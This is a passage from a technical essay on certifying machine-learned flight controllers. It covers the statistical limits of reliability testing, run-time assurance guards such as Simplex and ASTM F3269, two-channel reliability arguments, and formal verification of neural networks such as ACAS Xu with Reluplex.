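Butler and Finelli conceded that testing takes much less time for a system that rarely acts. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can check it against the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 days. Protection systems, which act only in an emergency, come closest to this case. Engineers specify them by the probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, showing a probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale for the software that shuts down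 the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

Faster computers have made it practical to demonstrate lower failure rates by testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports testing a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core, including the time to check every answer. Supporting a claim of one failure per million demands at 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which one core can run in four hours at that speed. For real-time software, where the claim is per hour, he agrees that millions of hours of testing are barely plausible.

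A flight controller such as the pitch network is the difficult case, because each output affects the next input. Each test must therefore be a stretch of flight, including the aircraft and weather, which simulators can also supply. A thousand machines, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months, enough in principle to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

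Large-scale simulation is the most serious challenge to the 1993 arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive testing has become feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are completely trustworthy. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits some condition that makes the network fail. Three billion failure-free hours in the simulator, or even three trillion, cannot raise the engineer's confidence in the real aircraft above about 99%, because doubt about the simulator's fidelity sets the limit.

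### Adding other evidence

Assessors never rely on testing alone, and they can reasonably ask why a statistical argument should. At Sizewell B they also had evidence about how the software was produced and an extensive automated analysis of its code. Littlewood describes a consensus among experts that the evidence as a whole supported 10⁻³ failures per demand, but not the original target of 10⁻⁴. A review of the wider plant found that 10⁻³ was enough. He calls this way of combining evidence informal, because nobody knows how much confidence a clean code analysis should add after a clean test, or how far the two overlap.

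In a Bayesian calculation, the other evidence enters as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test begins. An assessor who has studied the design may be able to defend one number, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. Hardly anyone can defend a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid having to choose one by using conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior consistent with the number the assessor can defend and uses the one that least supports the claim.

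Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before flight testing, that the pitch network fails on at most one approach in 10,000. The manufacturer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails on at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's belief puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that belief covers, and 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000. A network with the second rate violates the claim but is more likely to pass the tests than any worse network.

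Now the network flies 830 approaches without a failure.

| True failure probability | Prior | Chance of 830 clean approaches | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.436 | 0.044 |

The assessor's confidence in the claim is now 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. In general, with prior confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, a claimed rate p that is larger than ε, and n clean trials, it is

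θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The zero-failure bound, which ignores prior evidence, would require about 3,000 approaches. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence would need 5,710, so taking prior confidence into account does not always shorten the test. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. RAND estimated that showing that automated cars match human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues put the distance at 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million for one who is 10% confident.

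A flat prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, is less cautious than it may look to an assessor without evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46. The least favourable prior that gives the same probabilities as the flat prior to three broad ranges of failure probability requires 46,861.

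Failures and updates both add to the testing required. After a single death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior. If a network is retrained after the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's belief about the new version is weaker than the original belief about the old one.

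At aviation's rates, testing contributes little under this method. An assessor who is 90% confident that a controller fails less than 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour would need 830 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹. After a hundred thousand faultless hours, which is a large test programme, confidence has risen from 90% to only 90.0008%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that ultra-high targets require prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. Testing also cannot support any rate below the one in the prior. A manufacturer could state a stronger prior, but somebody would have to justify it.

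For conventional systems, confidence could come from counting how many similar products, checked in similar ways, had no dangerous faults. Learned controllers have no such history in aviation. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing confidence mainly from simpler safety subsystems that need not use machine learning, which shifts the argument away from the learned part.

### Which claims survive

The severity classes in the aircraft rules show the limit of what testing can demonstrate at 95% confidence for a continuously running controller, when the evidence is failure-free operation in real time.

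| Claimed rate per hour | Severity class with that limit | Failure-free hours | Test rigs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 |

A manufacturer could afford the rigs to test a claim for a major failure condition, which is also where the SAE and EUROCAE committee has set its ceiling for machine learning, though for a different reason. Real-time testing alone cannot support claims for hazardous or catastrophic conditions before service. The limit of what testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Engineers can justify much stronger claims for a protection system that they can test thousands of times an hour than for a flight controller. Littlewood and Strigini complain that readers credit them with numerical limits of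 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that they never set.

Testing can also support relative claims, provided the events compared happen often enough to count, as Waymo's injury crashes do. A manufacturer could compare the pitch network with the hand-written control law it replaces by counting hard landings or departures from the normal pitch range. If the network halved both, that would be real evidence that it flies better. It would not support any particular rate of aircraft loss, since a network might land more gently every day and still command full nose-down once in ten million hours.

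The argument does not imply that a learned controller is unsafe. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate beforehand, and notes that the service records of recent airliners bore out their makers' claims. Some defenders of the existing software standards argue that because testing is infeasible, certification should rest on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. There is even less evidence of how much learning assurance helps.

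They would prefer regulators to admit the doubt and make an open political decision about acceptable risk. A regulator could refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less stringent requirement for its first years of service. Strigini (2025), in a workshop talk, added that a formal argument can show that a claim is outlandish, and also that a more modest one might be provable once somebody finds the evidence it needs. Robotaxi companies already operate on roughly these terms, carrying passengers before there is enough data to tell whether their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

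## Letting a simpler system guard the learned one

If a manufacturer cannot show that a network almost never fails, it can try to make the network's failures harmless. The network flies the aircraft while a small conventional program monitors the aircraft's state. If the aircraft nears a dangerous state, the program disconnects the network and a simple backup controller takes over. The manufacturer certifies the monitor, the switch and the backup, and leaves the network uncertified. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s.

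Supporters argue that a network is hard to certify because it is large and opaque, and that the guard is neither. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the guard gets no harder to check as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the controller changes. Unlike a test or crash record, the guard's safety argument does not depend on the network's weights, so it would still hold if a manufacturer changed them every week.

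The guard also helps meet the ban on catastrophic single failures, because a wrong output from the network can no longer destroy the aircraft by itself. If the guard works, the safety argument covers every output the network could produce, so it doesn't depend on how often the network meets each condition and no longer needs the repeatability assumption. It still needs the assumption of bounded variability, because the backup can recover only from disturbances that its designers allowed for.

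### Where the backup must take over

A guard that waits until the aircraft breaks a rule acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet but cannot stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within the rules indefinitely. The network may fly the aircraft within the safe set up to the switching boundary, which lies just inside the set's edge.

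Suppose the pitch network is flying an aircraft over flat ground. The aircraft must never go below 1,000 feet, and it never descends faster than 100 feet per second. The backup pulls up at about 1.8 g, which accelerates the aircraft upwards at 25 feet per second squared. The monitor, the switch and the elevator together take one second to respond. From the fastest descent, leveling out then takes another 100 ÷ 25 = 4 seconds. In those five seconds, at no more than 100 feet per second, the aircraft loses at most 500 feet, so a monitor that switches to the backup at 1,500 feet keeps it from going below 1,000 feet whatever the network does.

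This boundary is safe but wasteful, because the aircraft descends more slowly as it pulls up. If it starts at descent rate v, with a delay τ and an upward acceleration a, it loses

vτ + v² ÷ 2a

which is 100 + 200 = 300 feet from the fastest descent. At lower descent rates, the monitor also has to assume that the network makes matters worse during the delay. If the worst command adds 16 feet per second to the descent rate in that second, the boundary moves as follows.

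| Descent rate when the monitor acts | Worst rate one second later | Height lost | Handover altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 16 ft/s | 14 ft | 1,014 ft |
| 20 ft/s | 36 ft/s | 54 ft | 1,054 ft |
| 50 ft/s | 66 ft/s | 146 ft | 1,146 ft |
| 100 ft/s (the limit) | 100 ft/s | 300 ft | 1,300 ft |

With the moving boundary, the network can cruise at 1,100 feet, which the fixed boundary would forbid. The guarantee holds only if the assumed physical limits do. If a downdraught halves the backup's upward acceleration, the pull-up from the fastest descent takes 400 feet instead of 200, and the aircraft bottoms out at 800 feet. The calculation would also fail if the network could descend faster than 100 feet per second, so another monitor has to enforce that limit.

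Here a formula gives the boundary in advance, but for an aircraft with many interacting states, engineers may be unable to compute a useful boundary. The guard can instead repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state during flight, and hand over when the simulated path only just stays within the rules. The path must end in a condition that the backup can maintain, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane flying a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulated path is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

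A hard switch can also jolt passengers and wear out actuators. Some guards therefore change the network's command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe. They do this with functions closely related to barrier certificates, which engineers use to prove that a controller stays within limits.

### The standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design into requirements. The standards body first published it in 2017, with unmanned aircraft in mind. It defines four components around the "complex function", which may be a neural network:

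- The input manager discards impossible readings and checks the rest for consistency, for example by comparing independent measurements.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the network's commands or both with a trigger threshold.
- The recovery function, which is the backup, must have an output ready at the moment of handover.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

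In the altitude example, the 1,000-foot floor is what ASTM calls a predefined bound, and the handover altitude is the trigger threshold. The aircraft may never reach the threshold under the network's control. If it does, the backup may bring the aircraft back and return control to the network, or it may keep flying the aircraft safely itself. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bound, the guard has failed. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

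They must also calculate coverage, the set of conditions in which both a monitor and a backup work. With D for the conditions each component covers, the formula is

D(guard) = [D(backup 1) ∪ D(backup 2) ∪ …] ∩ [D(monitor 1) ∪ D(monitor 2) ∪ …]

Suppose the monitor works from 120 to 340 knots, but the backup can pull up hard enough only above 150. The guard then covers 150 to 340 knots. Below 150, the manufacturer must add another backup or prohibit use of the network. Detecting that the aircraft has left the permitted conditions is a separate task.

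Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the guard needs the assurance level that the network's function would have required. If a failure of the pitch function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet Level A. This is realistic because the altitude monitor is a few lines of arithmetic that engineers can trace to requirements and test under DO-178C.

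ASTM also advises designers not to use a guard as a substitute for a well-designed network. This advice is necessary because nobody can be certain that a guard is perfect.

### When two probabilities may be multiplied

Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities to find the chance that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which multiplication is valid. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. The main system will eventually fail, but the simple one might contain no dangerous design fault, in which case no amount of use would make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call the simple system "possibly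 perfect". They ask assessors to estimate the probability that it does have such a fault, which can be multiplied by the main system's failure probability.

Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then

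P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p × q

The two events are independent because the complex channel's failure varies from demand to demand and is more likely on hard ones, while imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel's design. If an engineer already knows p, learning that the simple channel has a flaw doesn't change the probability that the complex channel will fail on the next demand.

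The argument has conditions. Perfection must mean freedom from dangerous failures, not agreement with a detailed specification, which may itself be wrong. The tests behind p must match real use, and the test rig must judge the answers correctly. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated, and often they are not. A failure of the complex channel in testing may suggest that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which casts doubt on the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C and assume that the system certainly fails if they are justified. The bound becomes

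C + (1 − C) × p × q

With p = 10⁻³, q = 10⁻² and C = 10⁻⁵, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If p and q are both 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵ because C dominates.

A flight controller works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby give a version for monitored systems in failures per hour:

rate of unguarded failures ≤ M + F × q

F is the network's failure rate and M is the rate of failures in parts the network and guard share, such as a sensor. They expect good design to make M much smaller than C. Suppose the pitch network has flown 300,000 hours without a failure, which supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the assessor puts the chance that the guard is imperfect at 10⁻⁴, multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Showing by testing alone that the network meets that limit would take 10,000 times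 as many hours. But if a shared altimeter gives both network and guard a wrong reading once in ten million hours, adding that rate brings the total to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundred times too high.

Confidence also falls when two claims are combined. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule under which assessors multiply the two claimed figures and add the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident in the network's rate and 90% confident in the guard's figure, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the product.

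The guard's figure, q, is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience of assigning them. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the method to computers that must finish each calculation before a deadline. They judge that the simple channel's probability of imperfection could be below 10⁻³, and possibly below 10⁻⁴. To show how badly such a judgement can go wrong, they cite a 1994 proof that messages on the CAN bus, a network that links computers in cars, would arrive on time. By the time others found a flaw in the proof in 2007, manufacturers had used the analysis in at least 20 million cars.

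The product also differs from an ordinary failure rate because every aircraft carries the same guard, so either all the guards are sound or all have the flaw. If all have the flaw, then under the worst assumption aircraft would be lost at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 30 a year for a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each. The 10⁻⁹ figure averages that outcome with a far more likely one in which the guard always works. A regulator that accepts the figure is accepting a one-in-10,000 chance that the whole fleet has a serious defect, although the first losses would presumably ground it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* relaxes the requirement that the simple channel be perfect and considers a "quasi-perfect" one instead.

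Aircraft guidelines already reflect some of this reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby note that the guidelines suggest meeting a Level A requirement with a Level C operating channel and a Level A monitor. The draft machine-learning standard from SAE and EUROCAE only goes up to Level C, so a learned controller might serve as the operating channel once the standard covers its type of learning.

### What has flown

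The best evidence that a guard works in service comes from one that monitors aircraft flown by human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in autumn 2014. The system simulates a recovery from the aircraft's current state and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

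In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing, aerial refuelling and failures of the equipment it depends on, and the pilot can switch it off. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when a collision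 was less than 1.5 seconds from becoming unavoidable.

This record shows that a simple guard can catch rare, fatal mistakes by a controller that nobody can certify line by line, but it does not show that a guard is nearly perfect. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS's reliability as 98%. A guard that missed one failure in fifty would cut a network's accident rate only fiftyfold, far short of the 10,000-fold cut required in the calculation above. Pilots also rarely fly at the ground by mistake, whereas a poor network might do it often.

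NASA tested a neural network in the flight controls of a modified F-15 in the 2000s. The network kept adapting in flight to compensate for damage, which engineers simulated by freezing one of the tail's control surfaces. They restricted the flight conditions and kept the aircraft's conventional control laws as a fallback. The network generally improved the pitch response, but it also left the pilot prone to setting off a rolling oscillation. The restrictions and the fallback let NASA discover this problem safely. An altitude floor would not have detected it, because an aircraft can handle badly without coming near the ground.

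The X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, provides the most direct test of learned controllers. Agents trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they fought simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and its systems could disconnect the agent at preset limits. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the pilots did not need to disengage the agent during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while an agent flew it.

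DARPA counted 21 test flights up to September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if the software had stayed the same and no pilot had intervened, the zero-failure bound would allow an intervention rate of up to 13% per flight. The flights show that teams can test learned controllers quickly behind a guard. They provide little evidence of how often those controllers go wrong, or of how a simpler automatic backup would perform, since the backup was a skilled human. Nagarajan and colleagues note that flight tests of autonomous aircraft usually rely on a safety pilot as a catch-all, but an aircraft without a crew cannot carry one.

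### When the guard and the network share a fault

A guard cannot correct an error in the information it relies on. If the altimeter reads 400 feet too high during the fastest descent in the altitude example, the monitor hands over at an indicated 1,300 feet, when the aircraft is really at 900. The aircraft then levels out at 600 feet, below the floor, even if the monitor's arithmetic is correct.

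For altitude, the usual remedy is to fit several independent sensors and compare them. A car has a harder problem because no instrument measures whether the way is clear. If the learned perception system misses a sofa, so does a guard that relies on that system's list of obstacles. A guard that uses a second network may miss it too, since *Synergistic Simplex (2026)* warns that learned components are prone to correlated faults. The paper proposes applying the Simplex idea to perception, with a safety channel that works alongside the learned one.

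An independent radar could detect any solid object ahead without identifying it, which would make the guard's code simple enough to check. But the radar may miss a sofa or react to a metal sign, and its errors vary with the situation. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitored quantity can be a reliable indicator of the danger it stands for, but never a perfect one. An engineer may therefore claim that the guard's code is possibly perfect, but must estimate the radar's misses separately and add them to the guard's estimated failures.

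### When there is no safe backup

A safety argument can rely on a backup only if the backup can bring the system to a safe state. At Sizewell B, the backup shuts down the reactor. A shuttle bus travelling at 20 km/h can brake gently to a halt in about ten metres. On a motorway at 120 km/h, stopping in the lane is the hazard that the braking network had to avoid. To pull over instead, the backup must find the lane markings, predict the surrounding traffic and choose a gap. A backup that can do this is nearly a second learned driver, with all the difficulties of the first.

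Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that engineers need not verify the backup in advance. Their guard checks each proposed plan during operation, so even the backup may be a neural network. In their simulations, networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the guard prevented every collision. Safety then depends on the guard accurately predicting how the aircraft and everything around it will move, which is easier among cooperating aircraft than among strangers' cars on a motorway.

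A guard on an unmanned aircraft can terminate the flight, which is not an option on an airliner. In a German Aerospace Center design for low-altitude cargo flights, the guard does this if the aircraft leaves a permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated one.

### Needless takeovers and work near the boundary

A guard can cause accidents as well as prevent them. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates impossible, so it treated them as a sign of a faulty data bus. The monitor worked as designed, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were still trying to recover.

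Trying to prevent false alarms can make a warning system miss real problems. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device had measured the low level, but the warning computer did not use its reading unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, would have monitored the distribution of fuel between tanks instead, which would have revealed the trouble earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

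A more reliable network does not reduce needless takeovers, because the guard alone causes them. Where a takeover is itself dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance that the guard has a flaw that triggers false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million. If the guard passes extensive testing without a false alarm, a chance of about one in a thousand could be enough.

The guard interferes most when normal work takes place near the boundary. On a typical approach, an airliner descends at about 12 feet per second. With the same one-second delay and pull-up as before, the backup needs 36 feet to stop the descent after a bad command, so it cannot protect the aircraft below that height. If the guard always enforced its boundary, the aircraft could never land. Cutting the delay to a fifth of a second reduces the unprotected height to about seven feet. Designers could also limit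 how far the network can move the elevator near the ground, or have a conventional controller make the landing.

A better backup enlarges the region in which the network may work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) gives a mobile robot several backup controllers and computes the safe region for the current situation as it drives. The guard maintained safety under injected faults and protected a learned controller trained to imitate another controller. In the traditional design, a backup that takes over stays in control for good. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a design that can return control to the network and retrain it on the commands that led to the takeover. Such retraining would conflict with aviation's preference for frozen policies, unless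 regulators accepted that the guard makes the weights irrelevant.

Frequent takeovers weaken the numerical argument too, because the guard could fail each time the network crosses the boundary. If the network crosses it once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100,000, F rises a hundredfold, and the bound on unguarded failures in the pitch example rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. A manufacturer that leaves the network uncertified would therefore still have to measure how often the guard intervenes and show that the rate stays low after each retraining.

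## Proofs and sampled guarantees about the policy itself

The guard in the altitude example cannot protect an aircraft below 36 feet on a typical approach, so safety in the last three seconds before touchdown depends entirely on whichever controller is flying. Designers can use a conventional controller for those seconds, but some researchers would rather show that the network itself behaves properly.

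Butler and Finelli treated software as a black box, but the developers of a trained network have all its weights, and a frozen network is a fixed mathematical function. A computer can therefore work out what the function does over a whole range of inputs at once, including untested ones. If a proof rules out a forbidden command everywhere in the envelope, nobody has to estimate how often the aircraft meets each condition, and their 1993 arithmetic does not apply. Where a proof isn't feasible, developers can run the policy from randomly chosen starting conditions and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails.

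### A policy that no engineer wrote

Much of the work on proof uses one test case, airborne collision avoidance. Since the 1990s airliners have carried TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote TCAS as a large collection of if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing any rule can alter the collision risk and the number of needless alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes therefore need extensive analysis, so hand-written logic can be hard to reason about too.

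Researchers computed the logic for its successor, ACAS X. They modelled the probabilities of how two aircraft move in the last minute before a possible collision, and assigned a penalty to each unwanted outcome. A method called dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At each earlier moment, it picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, using the expected penalties already calculated for later moments.

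Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. In one encounter, the probability of a collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 200 without an alert and 11 with one, so the system alerts. In a second encounter, the intruder is far away, and the two probabilities are one in 20,000 and one in a million. The expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.01, so the system does not alert. Repeating this calculation for every combination of positions and speeds produces the table of scores that ACAS X uses in flight.

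Developers tested the collision-avoidance system ACAS X on simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of real traffic, 1.5 million of them in one exercise. They could not judge it by waiting for collisions, because jets now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, or once in nine years at today's traffic. ACAS X became an international standard.

This is the best precedent for certifying computed policies. Aviation accepted logic that came out of an optimisation, on evidence that consisted largely of a model and a simulation. The precedent is limited, though, because an engineer can look up any entry in the table and trace it to explicit costs and probabilities. The version for airliners also only advises the pilots, and it matters only after air traffic control and the other layers of separation have failed.

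### Proving what a network cannot do

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Its table for turns takes more than two gigabytes, so researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the intruder's distance and heading, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

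Networks of this kind remain research systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two widely used open-source versions, HCAS and VCAS, as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. It also notes that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder. Simulated encounters can miss such an advisory because they test only individual points in a continuous input space.

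A verifier is a program that checks all the points together. It relies on the fact that each neuron in these networks outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Every neuron is therefore either on or off, and once those settings are fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated region that gives a forbidden output. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

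Suppose a network with two neurons sets a nose-down elevator command. Its only input, x, is the airspeed above target in tens of knots and ranges from −1 to 1. Neuron A outputs max(0, 2x), neuron B outputs max(0, x), and the command is A − B degrees. The command must never exceed 1.5 degrees.

A quick check bounds each neuron separately. A is at most 2 and B is at least 0, so the command is at most 2 degrees, which does not settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If A is on, x must be positive, so B is on too and the command is 2x − x = x, which is at most 1. If A is off, B is also off and the command is 0. The command therefore does not exceed 1 degree at any airspeed in the range.

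Two neurons have four on-off combinations, and here only two of them can occur. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the work probably grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It lets neurons break the on-off rule while it searches, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs have failed. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the limits it had worked out determined whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within a four-hour limit.

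The team then checked ten properties that a designer would care about. None of the 42 networks they checked ever output "clear of conflict" when an intruder was directly ahead. Another network always advised a strong right turn when an intruder was close by and approaching from the left. The program ran out of time on one property and showed that another was false. For the false one, it took eleven hours to find an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulation, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

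Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that still includes the ACAS Xu problems.

| Problem | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, distant and slower intruder, 2017 | 45 networks of 300 neurons | 4.6 days in total for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
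| ACAS Xu, intruder directly ahead, 2017 | 42 networks of 300 neurons | 7.8 hours in total |
| ACAS Xu, all ten properties, 2025 | 186 combinations of network and property | Limit of 116 seconds each |
| Stability of a simulated drone's controller, 2025 | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | Limit of 6 hours for the whole set |
| Small transformer image classifiers, 2025 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Limit of 100 seconds each |
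| A standard image classifier, VGGNet16, 2025 | 138 million parameters | Limit of 6 hours for the whole set |

The 2025 figures are the organisers' time limits, and a verifier that ran out of time scored nothing. The properties being checked also become narrower as the networks grow. A property for ACAS Xu can cover a large part of the operating envelope, while for an image classifier the property is usually that the label stays the same after a tiny change to one picture.

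The pitch network is on the easy side of this divide, with six inputs and about 4,000 weights, against five inputs and 13,000 parameters for an ACAS Xu network. A verifier can check its weights directly against a rule such as "below 500 feet, never command more than five degrees of nose-down elevator", which would restore an ability lost when the controller was learned. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it can rerun the check, perhaps overnight, but it would have to restart the flight-test record from zero.

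Proving properties of a car's camera network is hard, partly because of the computing power required and partly because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can state the property to be proved. One competition entry avoids this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers attached a second network that generates taxiway pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. A proof about the combined network covers every picture the generator can produce, but the generator may not produce some real conditions, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

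The verifier also has to be right. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds, so its developers said they could not guarantee correct answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes two sets of problems whose answers the organisers already know, only to catch faulty verifiers. As with the flawed CAN bus proof, a verifier's error could go unnoticed for years in every aircraft of a type.

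When some violations are acceptable, a yes-or-no answer can also be less useful than knowing how often a property fails. One of the ten properties failed on 35 networks, and the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advisory, which sometimes caused a needless turn when the intruder was far away. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, once someone supplies a distribution for the inputs. A rival method that split the problem exhaustively timed out on every ACAS Xu case.

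### From one decision to a whole flight

A network that never commands more than five degrees nose-down below 500 feet can still fly an aircraft into the ground by commanding four degrees for too long. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu concern a single decision. *Reluplex* left to future work the proof that an aircraft following the advisories avoids the intruder. That proof needs a model of how the aircraft responds and bounds on the wind and the other pilot's actions.

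Reachability analysis takes the set of states that the aircraft might be in now and calculates a set that must contain every state it could be in one step later. Suppose a verifier has proved that, whenever the pitch angle is within 5 degrees of its target, the network's command removes between 40% and 60% of the error by the next step. Suppose also that gusts add at most half a degree per step. At most 60% of the error remains, so the largest possible error after one step is

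0.6 × 5 + 0.5 = 3.5 degrees.

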